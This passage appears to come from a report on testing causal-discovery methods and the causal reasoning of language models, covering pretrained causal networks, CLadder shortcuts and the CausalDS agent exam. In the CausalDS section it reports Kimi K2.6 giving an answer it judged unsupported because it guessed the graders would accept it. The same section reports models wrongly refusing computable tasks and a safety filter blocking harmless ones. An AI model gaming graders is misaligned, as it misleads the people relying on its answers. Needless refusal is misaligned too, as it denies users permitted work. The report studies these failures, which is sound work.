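NOTEARS scored no better than the control on F1, although it made about half as many errors per graph on the random models (104 against 218). FoundCause, the best method in the table, is a neural network pretrained on simulated causal models. On 13 real datasets its score fell to 0.21, and another pretrained network, CDFM, led with 0.39. Some of that drop may come from mistakes in the published graphs, many of which rest on expert opinion. Li and colleagues also warn that a pretrained network can score well on simulated tests because the tests resemble its training data. Adding rows of data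 beyond about 2,000 helped little.

Physical test rigs avoid the problem of doubtful causal graphs. In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built two computer-controlled devices whose physics they understand. One is a tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarisers and light sensors, and the other is a wind tunnel with two fans, a hatch and pressure sensors. The computer can set most of the variables directly, and the researchers used randomised experiments to validate the causal graph. GES, and a related method that also uses data from interventions, found the strong, linear effects of the light source on the sensors. Both struggled with the nonlinear effects of the polarisers and the weak effects of small extra lights. In the wind tunnel, PCMCI+, a version of PC for measurements over time, did about as well as random guessing, even though the data suited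 its assumptions. These devices are far simpler than a battlefield or a hospital, so failure on them is a bad sign, though success would prove little about harder settings.

Experiments with the light tunnel also show how hidden causes affect methods that trace a fault back to its cause. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) reports that one of the methods tested scored 100% in 52 cases when the data included the faulty variable, and 50 points less when the researchers removed that variable.

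Business and military records tend to be messier than sensor readings, with rare actions and extreme values. In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) followed 2,901 American companies over 31 quarters. Accounting experts judged which of 71 corporate actions directly affect which of 11 financial figures. For each action, the researchers then measured how often each method ranked a figure the action directly affects above one it does not. Guessing would score 50%. Causal discovery methods scored between 53% and 70%, even though the researchers had tuned several of them on the experts' answers, while a plain correlation between action and later outcome scored 82%. Part of the correlation's lead arose because some financial figures are easier to affect than others. When the researchers instead compared different actions for the same figure, the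 correlation scored 64% and the discovery methods at most 58%.

The expert labels may contain errors, but the study also found that 40 of the 71 actions had too few cases to reliably detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. No algorithm can fix this shortage. An analyst can check for it before running any method by adding an artificial effect of known size to the data and counting how often a test detects that effect.

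### Estimating one effect

Most decisions don't require finding a whole causal graph. If an analyst has recorded every confounder of an action, machine learning can help adjust for them, especially when there are many and their influences are complicated.

The obvious way to estimate an action's effect is to train a model to predict the outcome, switch the action on and off in the model's input, and compare the predictions, but the resulting estimate can be biased. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Mourao, Hajage and colleagues, 2026) explains that prediction algorithms accept some bias in exchange for steadier predictions, and that an algorithm that gives the action little weight will shrink its estimated effect towards zero.

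Double machine learning, which the economist Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues published in 2018, reduces this bias by training two predictors. One predicts the action from the confounders, and the other predicts the outcome from the confounders. The analyst subtracts both predictions from what happened and regresses the leftover outcome on the leftover action. In the convoy records, 80% of convoys on high-threat routes have escorts and attackers hit 24% of them. On low-threat routes the figures are 20% and 4.5%. An escorted convoy on a dangerous route therefore has a leftover action of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and an unescorted one has −0.8. The regression over all 400 convoys gives a slope of −0.1125, the same 11.25-point benefit as the adjustment formula. (The match is exact because the confounder is so simple here. In general, this basic version gives more weight to groups in which the action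 varies more.)

The bias in the final estimate depends roughly on products of the two predictors' errors, so if each is off by a tenth, the estimate is off by only about a hundredth. The analyst makes each prediction with a model trained on other cases, so that memorised examples don't distort the result.

Causal forests estimate how an effect differs between cases. An ordinary decision tree splits the data into groups with different outcomes, whereas a causal tree looks for groups in which the action has different effects. In the convoy records, a causal tree would split on threat, because escorts save 20 convoys in 100 on dangerous routes and 2.5 in 100 on quiet ones. A forest averages many causal trees, and it typically uses some cases to choose the splits and others to measure the effects, to avoid finding differences that are only noise. Neither method can correct for a confounder that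 is missing from the records.

### Networks pretrained on simulated causal problems

Since 2025, researchers have been training neural networks to take in a whole table and return an effect directly. They call them prior-data fitted networks, or PFNs. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, trained theirs by repeating these steps for millions of artificial causal models:

1. The computer draws a causal model at random, including its graph, its rules and its noise.
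2. It generates a table of observations from the model.
3. It intervenes in the same model, setting the action to a chosen value, and records the outcomes.
4. The network receives the observations, the features of a new case and the chosen action, and outputs a probability for each possible outcome.
5. An algorithm adjusts the network's parameters so that the recorded outcome would have had a higher probability.

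Do-PFN has 7.3 million parameters and was trained for 48 hours on one graphics card. Once trained, it can estimate effects without a causal graph or further training. Across six kinds of simulated problem, it did about as well as methods that had the true graph, and better than causal forests and double machine learning. It also worked on small datasets.

The theorem that observations alone cannot settle most causal questions still holds here, because the missing information comes from the simulator. In the earlier file of matching X and Y, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) was 1 for the switch and 0.5 for the hidden coin. If the simulator produces switches nine times as often as coins, the best answer a network can learn is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If coins are nine times as common, it is 0.55. The file is the same in both cases, and adding rows changes neither answer. *FADO* (2026), which describes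 a related network, gives the general result that when several causal models fit the observations equally well, the network learns an average of their effects, weighted by how often the simulator produces each model.

CausalPFN, another network from 2025, makes a stronger assumption. According to *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026), its training data never contain hidden confounders. If convoy records left out the drivers' experience, nothing in CausalPFN's training would lead it to allow for that. Do-PFN was trained on simulated data that do include hidden confounders, and its uncertainty grew when Robertson and colleagues hid one. That increase is useful, but the size of the uncertainty is right only if hidden confounders are about as common and as strong in the real world as in the simulator. Robertson and colleagues say that the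 network's performance depends critically on how well the simulated models capture real ones.

The 2026 successors mostly change what the simulator covers or how efficiently the network learns from it. CausalFM is trained separately for recorded confounders, front-door paths and instruments. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) trains a network on both outcomes of each simulated case, with and without the action. Noise that the two outcomes share cancels out, so the network can learn an effect from fewer cases. This makes estimates more precise, but it doesn't help when a table violates the simulator's assumptions.

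### Estimates checked against known effects

Mourao and colleagues tested CausalPFN under conditions that should have suited it. They calculated how often each type of patient in two real medical datasets received the treatment and had the outcome, then generated new patients from those frequencies. They therefore knew the true effect, and the data included every confounder. With 1,000 patients, CausalPFN's 95% intervals contained the true effect only 54.3% of the time in one scenario and 67.6% in the other. When the researchers adjusted for the confounders with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, the intervals contained it 94.5% and 95.4% of the time.

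More data made the results worse in the first scenario, where the figure had been 76.3% with 200 patients. The intervals became less than half as wide, but the average error stayed at about 3 percentage points, on a true effect of about 6. An unadjusted comparison of treated and untreated patients was off by about 6 points, so CausalPFN removed only about half of the confounding. Two scenarios with yes-or-no variables are a narrow test, but in these cases the output gave users no sign of the error.

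Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, compared the pretrained networks with methods that apply an explicit formula. They simulated 40 worlds and gave every method the same cases from each, varying only whether the table included the confounder, a mediator, an instrument or indirect measurements of the confounder. CausalFM performed best with the instrument. In the other three settings, the lowest errors came from TabPFN, a network pretrained only for prediction, combined with the right causal formula for the setting. When the researchers reversed the confounder's influence in the simulated worlds but left the true effect alone, CausalPFN's estimates changed, though they should not have. When the researchers doubled the true effect, Do-PFN's estimates did not change to match.

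Researchers can use randomised trials to check causal methods on real data. The economist Robert LaLonde introduced this approach in 1986 with a trial of job training. He replaced the trial's control group with people from general surveys and found that many standard methods then failed to reproduce the trial's result. Jung and colleagues used a simulated version of these data. With one of the two survey groups, CausalPFN's squared error was about a tenth of a causal forest's and less than an eighth of Do-PFN's. But the simulation assumes that the recorded variables include every confounder, and an analyst of the original data could not know whether they did.

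They also used three real trials, one of HIV drugs and two of bonuses for unemployed people who found work. The outcome was something measured before the treatment began, such as earlier earnings, so the true effect was zero for everyone. In one of the bonus trials, Do-PFN's squared error was nearly 80 times CausalFM's. This test detects invented effects, but a system that always estimated zero effect would get a perfect score. CausalFM did well here and was among the worst on the job training data, so its estimates may simply lean towards zero. None of these tests compares a pretrained network's estimate from observational records with a trial of the same treatment in similar people, which would be the most informative comparison for a decision-maker.

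### What to demand from a developer

A developer should write down which causes the method assumes the records include, what form it assumes the relationships take and, for a pretrained network, which kinds of causal model generated its simulated training data. Someone who knows how the records were produced can then judge whether those assumptions are plausible. The developer should also report how a trivial method, such as sorting variables by variance or computing correlations, performs on the same data.

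Two checks can be run without knowing the true causes. One is to change the units, for example from kilometres to metres, and run the method again, because a causal conclusion should not depend on the units. The other is to draw new samples of the same size from the rows of data, allowing repeats, and count how often each arrow reappears. With the 400 convoy records, PC would keep the line between escort and hit in no more than about a quarter of such samples, so neither its presence nor its absence is reliable. An arrow can pass both checks and still be false. The false arrow from lost radio contact to lateness would remain after any change of units and in nearly every new sample.

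Errors like that one show up when someone intervenes and measures the result. The evaluator should withhold the results of at least one intervention from the developer, ask for a prediction, and then compare it with those results. In the convoy example, the intervention could be a period in which officers assigned escorts by coin toss. With 200 convoys in each group, the measured benefit would usually fall within about 7 percentage points of the true one. That is precise enough to distinguish the 11-point benefit predicted by adjustment from the 4.5-point harm suggested by the pooled records, but not from a 5-point benefit.

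## Testing whether a language model reasons about causes

A language model learns from text to predict how a passage continues, so it can use knowledge that a table of numbers leaves out. The PC algorithm could not determine from its columns whether mud delays convoys or delays cause mud, but any current language model can. Researchers dispute whether such answers come from reasoning about causes or from repeating what was in the training text. The difference matters most when a commander faces a situation that nobody has written about.

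### Recited or worked out

Kıcıman and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, gave models only the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one causes the other. GPT-4 chose correctly in 97% of cases, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier method, which worked from data. A model this accurate saves experts a lot of work, however it reaches its answers, because someone has to supply the causal directions that data alone can't determine. GPT-4 also did well on what-if questions about short everyday scenes, which is harder to explain as looking up a known fact.

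Zečević, Willig and colleagues replied in the same year with *Causal Parrots*, which pointed out that text is full of sentences saying what causes what. A system that learns only which sentences go together will therefore answer correctly about well-documented matters, even though it has no causal model for working out the answer to a new question. This explains the success with altitude and temperature, and it predicts errors where a case differs from the usual one. For example, most texts suggest that armed escorts protect convoys, but they may not in a sector where attackers look for escorts as a sign of valuable cargo.

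In 2023, Zhijing Jin and colleagues built two tests that rely less on well-known facts. For CLadder, a program picks a causal graph and some probabilities, computes the answer to a causal question, and writes the problem as a short story with a yes/no question. The roughly 10,000 questions cover what is observed, what would happen if someone acted, and what would have happened if things had been different. In Corr2Cause, each question lists which variables correlate and which are independent, and the model must decide whether a causal claim follows, much as the PC algorithm decides where to draw arrows. Seventeen models did little better than guessing on Corr2Cause. Models trained on examples of the task did well until the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

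CLadder could not settle whether language models reason about causal structure or rely on familiar words. Yu and Zhou (2026) note in *Caliper* that GPT-4's original score of 62% fits both accounts, because every question contains a causal structure as well as everyday words such as "smoking" and "cancer". A better test has to separate the effect of the structure from that of the words.

### The same problem in different words

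Yu and Zhou took 1,500 CLadder questions and replaced the variable names with placeholders, so smoking became X1 and cancer became X2. The graph, the numbers and the correct answers stayed the same, so a model that works from the graph and the numbers should do equally well on both versions. Yu and Zhou tested fourteen models, ranging from 3.8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

When placeholders replaced words in CLadder's questions about actions, the average accuracy of the five smallest models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%. The nine larger models lost a similar 6.7 points. Accuracy fell most in stories whose answers most readers already know, by 21 points for vaccines and 12 for smoking. Replacing words that were already made up made almost no difference, so the placeholders themselves did not cause the drop.

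Yu and Zhou also replaced every noun in two multiple-choice tests of everyday causal knowledge, CRASS and e-CARE, and the larger models lost 29.6 and 18.0 points respectively. These drops are less damaging than they look, because the questions come without a causal graph and a careful human reader would lose accuracy too. The CLadder result is easier to interpret, but these models found CLadder hard to begin with. On its questions about observations, the five smallest scored about 51% before any change, no better than guessing, so their scores had little room to fall.

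None of the fourteen models is a current frontier model, and the larger ones had to answer without writing out their reasoning. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5.5 reason before it answered. It got 94.7% of ordinary CLadder questions right, 94.1% of those with made-up words and 95.2% of those that contradict common sense, so familiarity with the words doesn't explain its scores.

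*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) tests whether language models answer causal questions by matching wording. It uses pairs of questions that mention the same three events but have opposite answers. In one pair, the answers differ because the monsoon causes both higher umbrella sales and traffic jams, but the higher sales don't cause the jams. One question from each pair is in the training data and the other is in the test, so a model that copies the answer to the most similar question it has seen will be wrong. Other pairs have a different causal structure and reversed answers, so a model can't infer the answer from the form of the question either.

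They tried four approaches with one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

| Test accuracy | Common cause | Chain | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the task | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Training on answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Training on answers with written reasoning | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| The same, with the reasoning gradually dropped | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

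When Wang and colleagues put an irrelevant passage before the reasoning, the model trained on full written reasoning lost 16.1 points on average, and the one trained on progressively less of it lost 9.2. In the second row, the model scored about the same as it did without training. Wang and colleagues take these weak results as a sign that it relied on similar wording, but a model that relied on nothing else would have scored close to zero.

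CausalFlip also doesn't settle the original dispute, because its questions don't state a causal graph. A model must already know, for example, that monsoons increase umbrella sales, so it could answer every question correctly by accurately recalling causal facts. A model with three billion parameters is also far too small to be representative of the systems that an army or a hospital would now buy.

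### Answers hidden in the questions

GPT-5.5's 94.7% on CLadder might still come from something other than causal reasoning. Clarke and colleagues examined the program that writes the questions and found that the wording often gives away the answer. Many questions about average effects give the chance of an outcome with and without the action, then ask whether the action increases or decreases it. A model can answer nearly all of these by comparing the first two numbers in the text, even when the question contains seven. In the questions about common effects, the answer doesn't depend on the numbers. It is "no" if the question is whether one variable affects the other, and "yes" if the question is whether it doesn't.

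The researchers then trained a random forest, a simple method that averages many decision trees, on superficial features such as the length of a question, its first two numbers and the presence of words like "increase". It scored 87%. When they deleted the background and the description of the causal graph from the questions, the scores of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above guessing after the researchers deleted numbers needed to compute the answer. Tiny changes sometimes had a larger effect. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but almost never after they removed "hard" from "hard-working".

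Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the models saw CLadder questions in their training data and learned patterns in how the program generates them. Some of their results don't fit this. The common-effect questions should be the easiest for such a model, since the random forest got every one of them right, yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 69.7% on them with reasoning switched on. On one type of what-if question, the random forest did no better than guessing (48.6%), while GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.0%. Deleting numbers is also a weaker test than it seems, because someone who learns only that 90% of treated patients recovered would sensibly bet that the treatment helps, and would be right more than half the time. CLadder scores therefore can't establish that a model reasons about causes, though the best models may be doing more than using shortcuts.

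The models did much worse on CounterBench, an independent set of what-if questions with abstract variable names. All the commercial models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, including those that scored above 90% on CLadder. The random forest scored 79.1%, so the answers to CounterBench's questions can often be predicted from their wording too. The commercial models can easily do the arithmetic, so their scores, which are close to guessing, might also come from a fault in the questions or from the prompt, which called for a one-word answer.

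Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping secret the program that generates a test, or at least reporting how well a simple model does after training on the public examples. An evaluator can also use their deletion test, which removes the fact that decides the question. If the system still gives the same confident answer, that answer did not depend on the fact.

### Stories with data from a hidden causal model

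Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, built a test that comes closer to an analyst's work. The test-takers are agents, which here means language models that can write and run code. Each problem comes about as follows:

1. A program draws a causal graph from a stock of small patterns, such as chains and common causes, and sometimes joins several together.
2. A language model names the variables and writes a story about them. Automatic checks compare the story with the graph and send it back if an arrow is missing or reversed.
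3. The program gives each variable a rule and some random noise, then generates a table of data.
4. In the harder versions, the program replaces some variables with noisy measurements and reveals their true values in only 4% to 15% of the training rows.
5. The agent receives the story, the table and a question, and works without internet access. If the story's causal graph makes the effect impossible to compute from such data, the correct answer is to abstain.

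In one story, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigation. Whether they irrigate depends on the subsidy and on how easily water passes through the soil, which nobody has measured. Irrigation and the soil both affect erosion. The data show how much farmers irrigate and how much soil they lose, but they don't determine the average effect of irrigation on erosion.

Twelve models took a realistic exam of 100 tasks, whose mix imitates published causal studies, and a hard exam of 200 tasks. Each model took each exam three times. On the realistic exam, GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the discrete tasks, which have a clearly right or wrong answer, such as the direction of an effect or the decision to abstain. These tasks make up about a third of that exam. Numerical estimates have a separate score.

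| Discrete tasks passed | Realistic exam | Hard exam | Hard exam, instrument stories | Hard exam, front-door stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% | 77.3% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 83.9% | 83.3% | 35.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 73.0% | 66.7% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 69.0% | 81.8% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 64.5% | 30.3% | 61.1% |
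| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 47.4% | 37.9% | 4.2% |

Claude Fable 5.1 scored low on the realistic exam partly because its provider's safety filter blocked some harmless tasks. Leban and colleagues removed stories that triggered the filter before assembling the hard exam, so this model's scores in the two columns aren't quite comparable.

All twelve models easily read the causal graph out of the story, recovering it perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts on the realistic exam. They also correctly answered at least 82% of the discrete questions that had an answer. But they differed widely in deciding when to abstain. GPT-6 Astra decided correctly in 95.8% of the relevant cases, GPT-5.5 in 72.5%, and the other ten in 29% to 60%.

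Numerical estimates were less reliable than the discrete answers, even for the best models. GPT-6 Astra ranked only fourth overall on the hard exam, behind GLM 5.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, mainly because its uncertainty intervals were poor. Every model's 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate was about right but the interval was too narrow. A commander who reads "between 9 and 13 points" would then be more confident in the figure than the data justify.

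In one task, nearly all cases in the lower half of the confounder's range had received the treatment and almost none at the top had, so there were few treated and untreated cases with similar confounder values to compare. The true effect was 0.42. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated it at 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in three runs on the same files because it chose a different way of adjusting each time. Running a system several times is an easy way to find such cases. Agreement between runs is weak evidence that the estimate is right, since in another task every model made the same error every time.

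These results are hard to explain as recitation of causal facts. The stories and tables are new, and a hidden program generates the effects, so no text contains them. Leban and colleagues planted some real causal pairs in the stories, but the results stayed stable when they changed only the story and the names. A defender of the parrot account could answer that GPT-6 Astra recites methods instead of facts, since textbooks explain what to do with an instrument and the exam draws on only about a dozen basic patterns. That difference matters little to someone who needs a decision, as long as the model picks the right method for a case it has never seen.

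The test is also limited in practice because each story gives the true causal graph, including the variables nobody measured, and real convoy files don't. A model that does well can be expected to work out what follows from a set of causal assumptions, but someone else still has to check that the assumptions are true. Leban and colleagues have also published their generator, so future models could learn its patterns, as may have happened with CLadder.

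### Claiming too much and refusing too much

The most common mistake, accounting for 59% of the wrong discrete answers across both exams, was to claim an effect that the data could not support. Nearly two thirds of these claims came from stories with an instrument, such as the subsidy in the irrigation story. Many models reasoned that no set of variables could remove the confounding, and concluded that the instrument must give the answer.

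But an instrument gives the effect only for the cases whose action depended on it. In the garage example, that was a benefit of 10 percentage points for 40% of convoys. The same records can fit an average benefit over all convoys of 4 points, if escorts do nothing for the other 60%, or 16 points, if escorts lower the risk for those convoys by 20 points.

Analysts often close this gap by assuming that the effect is the same for everyone. This can be reasonable if they state the assumption and someone checks it. In the irrigation task, Claude Opus 4.8 relied on a similar assumption that was not in the story. Kimi K2.6 correctly concluded that the instrument wasn't enough, but still gave the unsupported answer because it guessed that the graders would accept it. A decision-maker who saw only the final answer would not learn of either problem.

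The opposite mistake, refusing to estimate an effect that can be computed, made up 19% of the wrong discrete answers and occurred mostly in front-door stories. Models identified the hidden common cause and answered that the effect couldn't be computed, without trying to use the measured variable between cause and effect. On the hard exam's 30 front-door tasks, the average pass rate was 40.8%. GPT-6 Astra reached 86.7%, Claude Fable 5.1 reached 83.3%, and the next best model reached 61.1%. The average somewhat understates how well the models did, because it counts wrongful refusals as failures but leaves out good numerical estimates.

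Caution alone doesn't solve the problem, because a system that always refused would get every instrument story right and every front-door story wrong. GPT-5.5 leaned toward refusing, and passed 81.8% of instrument stories but only 16.1% of front-door stories. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned toward answering, and passed 30.3% and 61.1%. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did well on both. An evaluator therefore needs both kinds of question, drawn from the field in which the system will work. For convoys, one story could mention garage breakdowns and leave the officers' reasons for assigning escorts unrecorded. The system should then decline to give an average effect for all convoys, or name the assumption it needs. Another story could say that escorts protect convoys only by jamming radio signals, and include records of the jammers. In that case the system should compute the effect.

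It also helps to read the plan a model states first. Leban and colleagues examined the reasoning of eight leading models and found that in 61% of the wrong discrete answers, the error was already in that plan. An analyst who knows the methods could stop the work there, before a precise-looking number makes the plan seem sound.

### Training on generated problems

Developers can try to improve a model that is weak at causal questions by training it on more of them. Real questions with known answers are scarce because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had a language model write causal models as computer programs, adding one variable at a time up to ten. Running a program gives the correct answer to any question about an action or a what-if. The variables had meaningless four-letter names so that knowledge of the world could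 not help.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on its own correct attempts at the questions. The training started with causal models of two variables and moved up to eight. With the same number of questions, this progression worked better than training only on the smallest or only on the largest causal models.

| Share of questions answered correctly | Meaningless names | Medical names |
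|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, a newer model without this training | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5 without this training | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The scores are low partly because an answer counted only if the model predicted every variable correctly. Training added 24 points on new problems of the kind the model had practised and 13 points when the variables had medical names, so about half of the gain carried over to a new subject. Scores also rose on medical problems in ordinary language and on problems that other researchers had built. But the newer Qwen model did better on the medical problems without this training. Astorga and colleagues say the gains don't guarantee that the model has learned causal mechanisms that hold everywhere.

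Gains from training on CLadder carried over less convincingly to other problems. Clarke and colleagues trained four small models that had scored between 52% and 64% on CLadder, and after 16,000 examples all four scored above 94%. On CounterBench, versions trained on 4,000 examples scored between 59% and 72%, up from about 50% before training but below the random forest's 79.1%. The models may therefore have carried over habits of wording rather than a skill. Developers who report large gains from training on generated problems should show results on problems that a different team wrote with a different program.

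CauSim also leaves out the decision that caused most of the trouble in CausalDS, which is whether to answer or abstain. Its questions state the complete causal model, with the rule for every variable, so the language model only has to apply the rules. It gets no practice in noticing that a confounder is missing from the records or that an instrument covers only some of the cases. To teach that, developers would have to include problems whose correct answer is to abstain, along with similar problems that can be answered, so that the language model doesn't learn to refuse them all.

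## Testing how a system weighs context

Real case files mix relevant facts with many irrelevant ones. A system weighs context well if it uses the relevant facts, ignores the rest, and notices when one detail overturns the usual reading of a case. Signs of a school were such a detail, and they went unheeded before the 2026 strike on Minab, Iran.

Whether a detail bears on the answer is a causal question. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts what is in view of a car into three categories. Something is active if removing it would have changed the car's speed or direction, such as a green light at a junction. It is dormant if it has no influence now but could gain some within half a second through one realistic move, such as a pedestrian waiting by the crossing. Anything else, such as a car parked on the shoulder, is a distractor. The researchers asked 13 models, most of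 them small, causal questions about such scenes. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing, and four did worse than guessing.

### Why training rewards shortcuts

Any cue that predicts the label lowers a system's average error in training, whether or not the connection will last. In an invented example, a classifier has to tell military trucks from civilian ones in photographs, with equal numbers of each. The truck's shape points to the right answer in 90% of the photos. In the training photos, 95% of the military trucks are on dirt roads and 95% of the civilian ones are on paved roads, and the two cues err independently. If a truck has a civilian shape but stands on a dirt road, the probability that it is military is:

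(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 68%

The classifier that makes the fewest errors on these photos therefore follows the road whenever the cues disagree, and it scores 95%. In a region with only dirt roads, it would call every truck military and be wrong about half of them. A classifier that used only the shape would still be right 90% of the time there, but it would not be selected in training, even with more photos from the same source, because it scores lower on those photos.

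*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites two well-known examples from 2018 and 2019. Bird classifiers mistook land birds for water birds when the background was water. Systems trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays could rely on metal tokens, which technicians place in the frame. Both the tokens and the share of patients with pneumonia differ between hospitals, so a token helps predict the disease without being a sign of it.

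### Newer models on the same kind of test

Vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, learn from far more varied data than those classifiers did, but they still rely on shortcuts. Yang and colleagues started from questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and identified 124 misleading cues, such as an umbrella on a sunny day or ski poles held by someone walking. They then generated ten new images for each cue. None of the 15 models tested answered more than 51.5% of the questions about these images correctly, when guessing would have scored 40.7%. The same models answered between 64% and 85% of ordinary questions correctly. The gap overstates the problem in everyday use, because the researchers kept only cues that had lowered the score of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

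Training models on some of the misleading cues helped them handle others. One small model's accuracy on unfamiliar cues rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its performance on ordinary images dropped by about 14%, apparently because it had been relying partly on shortcuts for those images.

Larger models are not reliably better at handling misleading context. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) covers 194 models that match images to captions. In one test, the models had to tell town cars from country cars when the background and a nearby object, such as a cow or a traffic light, could both mislead. The researchers recorded each model's accuracy on the combination where it did worst. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with ordinary image recognition but only 0.05 with worst-case accuracy. The training data mattered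 more. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7% in the worst case, while those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size averaged 54.1%. All of these models are much smaller than current chat assistants, so the lack of a size effect may not extend to those assistants.

A system can also fail by missing a change in the detail that decides the answer. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images that differ in one countable feature, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. They asked 16 models to count the feature. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the number that would be correct for the normal image. They did this more often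 when the researchers had removed something (about 65% of answers) than when they had added something (22% to 36%).

Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal images, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right, so accuracy on typical cases was a poor guide to accuracy on unusual ones. Warning the models that some images had unrealistic counts added only 4.3 points on average. The researchers mostly switched reasoning off, but switching it on for four models added only 3.8 points. They did not test the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

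### X-rays and the notes that come with them

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, kept the question fixed and swapped in another patient's X-ray. A correct answer should stay the same if both patients or neither had the condition in question, and change if only one did. Gemma-4-26B kept 77.7% of the correct answers that should have stayed the same and changed 53.6% of those that should have changed. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question, so swapping the X-ray never changed its answer.

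Ordinary accuracy scores did not show whether a system's answers depended on the X-rays. A language model that received no X-rays scored 55.3% on the full set of questions, higher than two of the systems that did receive them. On a subset in which every patient had the condition, it scored 91.8%. The systems' confidence did not show this dependence either, because it was no higher when a correct answer depended on the area that radiologists had marked as showing the condition.

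In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) kept each X-ray the same and changed the information that came with it. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 240 X-rays and a list of 12 possible answers. When a preliminary note suggested the wrong finding, the models on average changed 78.1% of the answers they had got right from the image alone. In 85.3% of these cases, the new answer was the one in the note. Misleading images, such as another patient's earlier X-ray, also changed many answers, but the new answer matched the wrong finding they suggested in only 17.6% of cases.

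Some of this trust in text may be sensible, even though it looks blind. The models identified only 8% to 36% of findings from the image alone, so some of the correct answers they gave up were probably lucky guesses. Each case also had a version with a correct note. GPT-5.5 scored 30.4% without a note, 70.8% with a correct one and 10.8% with a misleading one. If half of all notes were wrong, it would still average 40.8%, which is higher than its score without notes. A system that reads images badly should rely on a competent colleague's note. The same result would be more worrying in a system that reads images well, and an evaluator would have to test such a system separately.

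### Three causal questions about one passage

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models use context to answer causal questions. It contains 4,145 short passages, each with three multiple-choice questions. The first asks what caused an event in the passage or what the event led to, the second asks what a new action would do, and the third asks what would have happened if something had been different. Because all three questions use the same passage, differences between their scores can't come from some passages being harder than others. The researchers also dropped any cause-and-effect pair that leading models could link without the passage.

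| Correct answers, without worked examples | Cause or effect in the passage | Effect of a new action | Outcome if things had been different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0% | 78.1% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 78.0% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.2% | 78.2% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

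A model with four billion parameters came close to much larger ones at finding a cause in the text, but fell far behind on the other questions. Each wrong option was one of four types, so the researchers could also see what kinds of mistakes the models made. They analysed two models in detail, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-4B.

On questions about a cause in the passage, the most common mistake was to choose a true but irrelevant fact. Asked why a car crashed, for example, a model might choose "the car was driving on Main Street" instead of the brake failure. Mistakes of this kind made up 45.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors and 55.4% of Qwen3-4B's. On questions about what would have happened otherwise, most wrong answers were unfaithful to the text. Of Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers, 50.5% had no basis in the passage and another 26.3% contradicted the passage or the question.

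Distraction remained a problem on the harder questions, although the percentages might suggest that it mattered less. Gemini 3 Flash chose an irrelevant fact about 190 times on the first type of question and 230 times on the third. Its unfounded answers rose from about 120 to 700, so distraction made up a smaller share of its errors.

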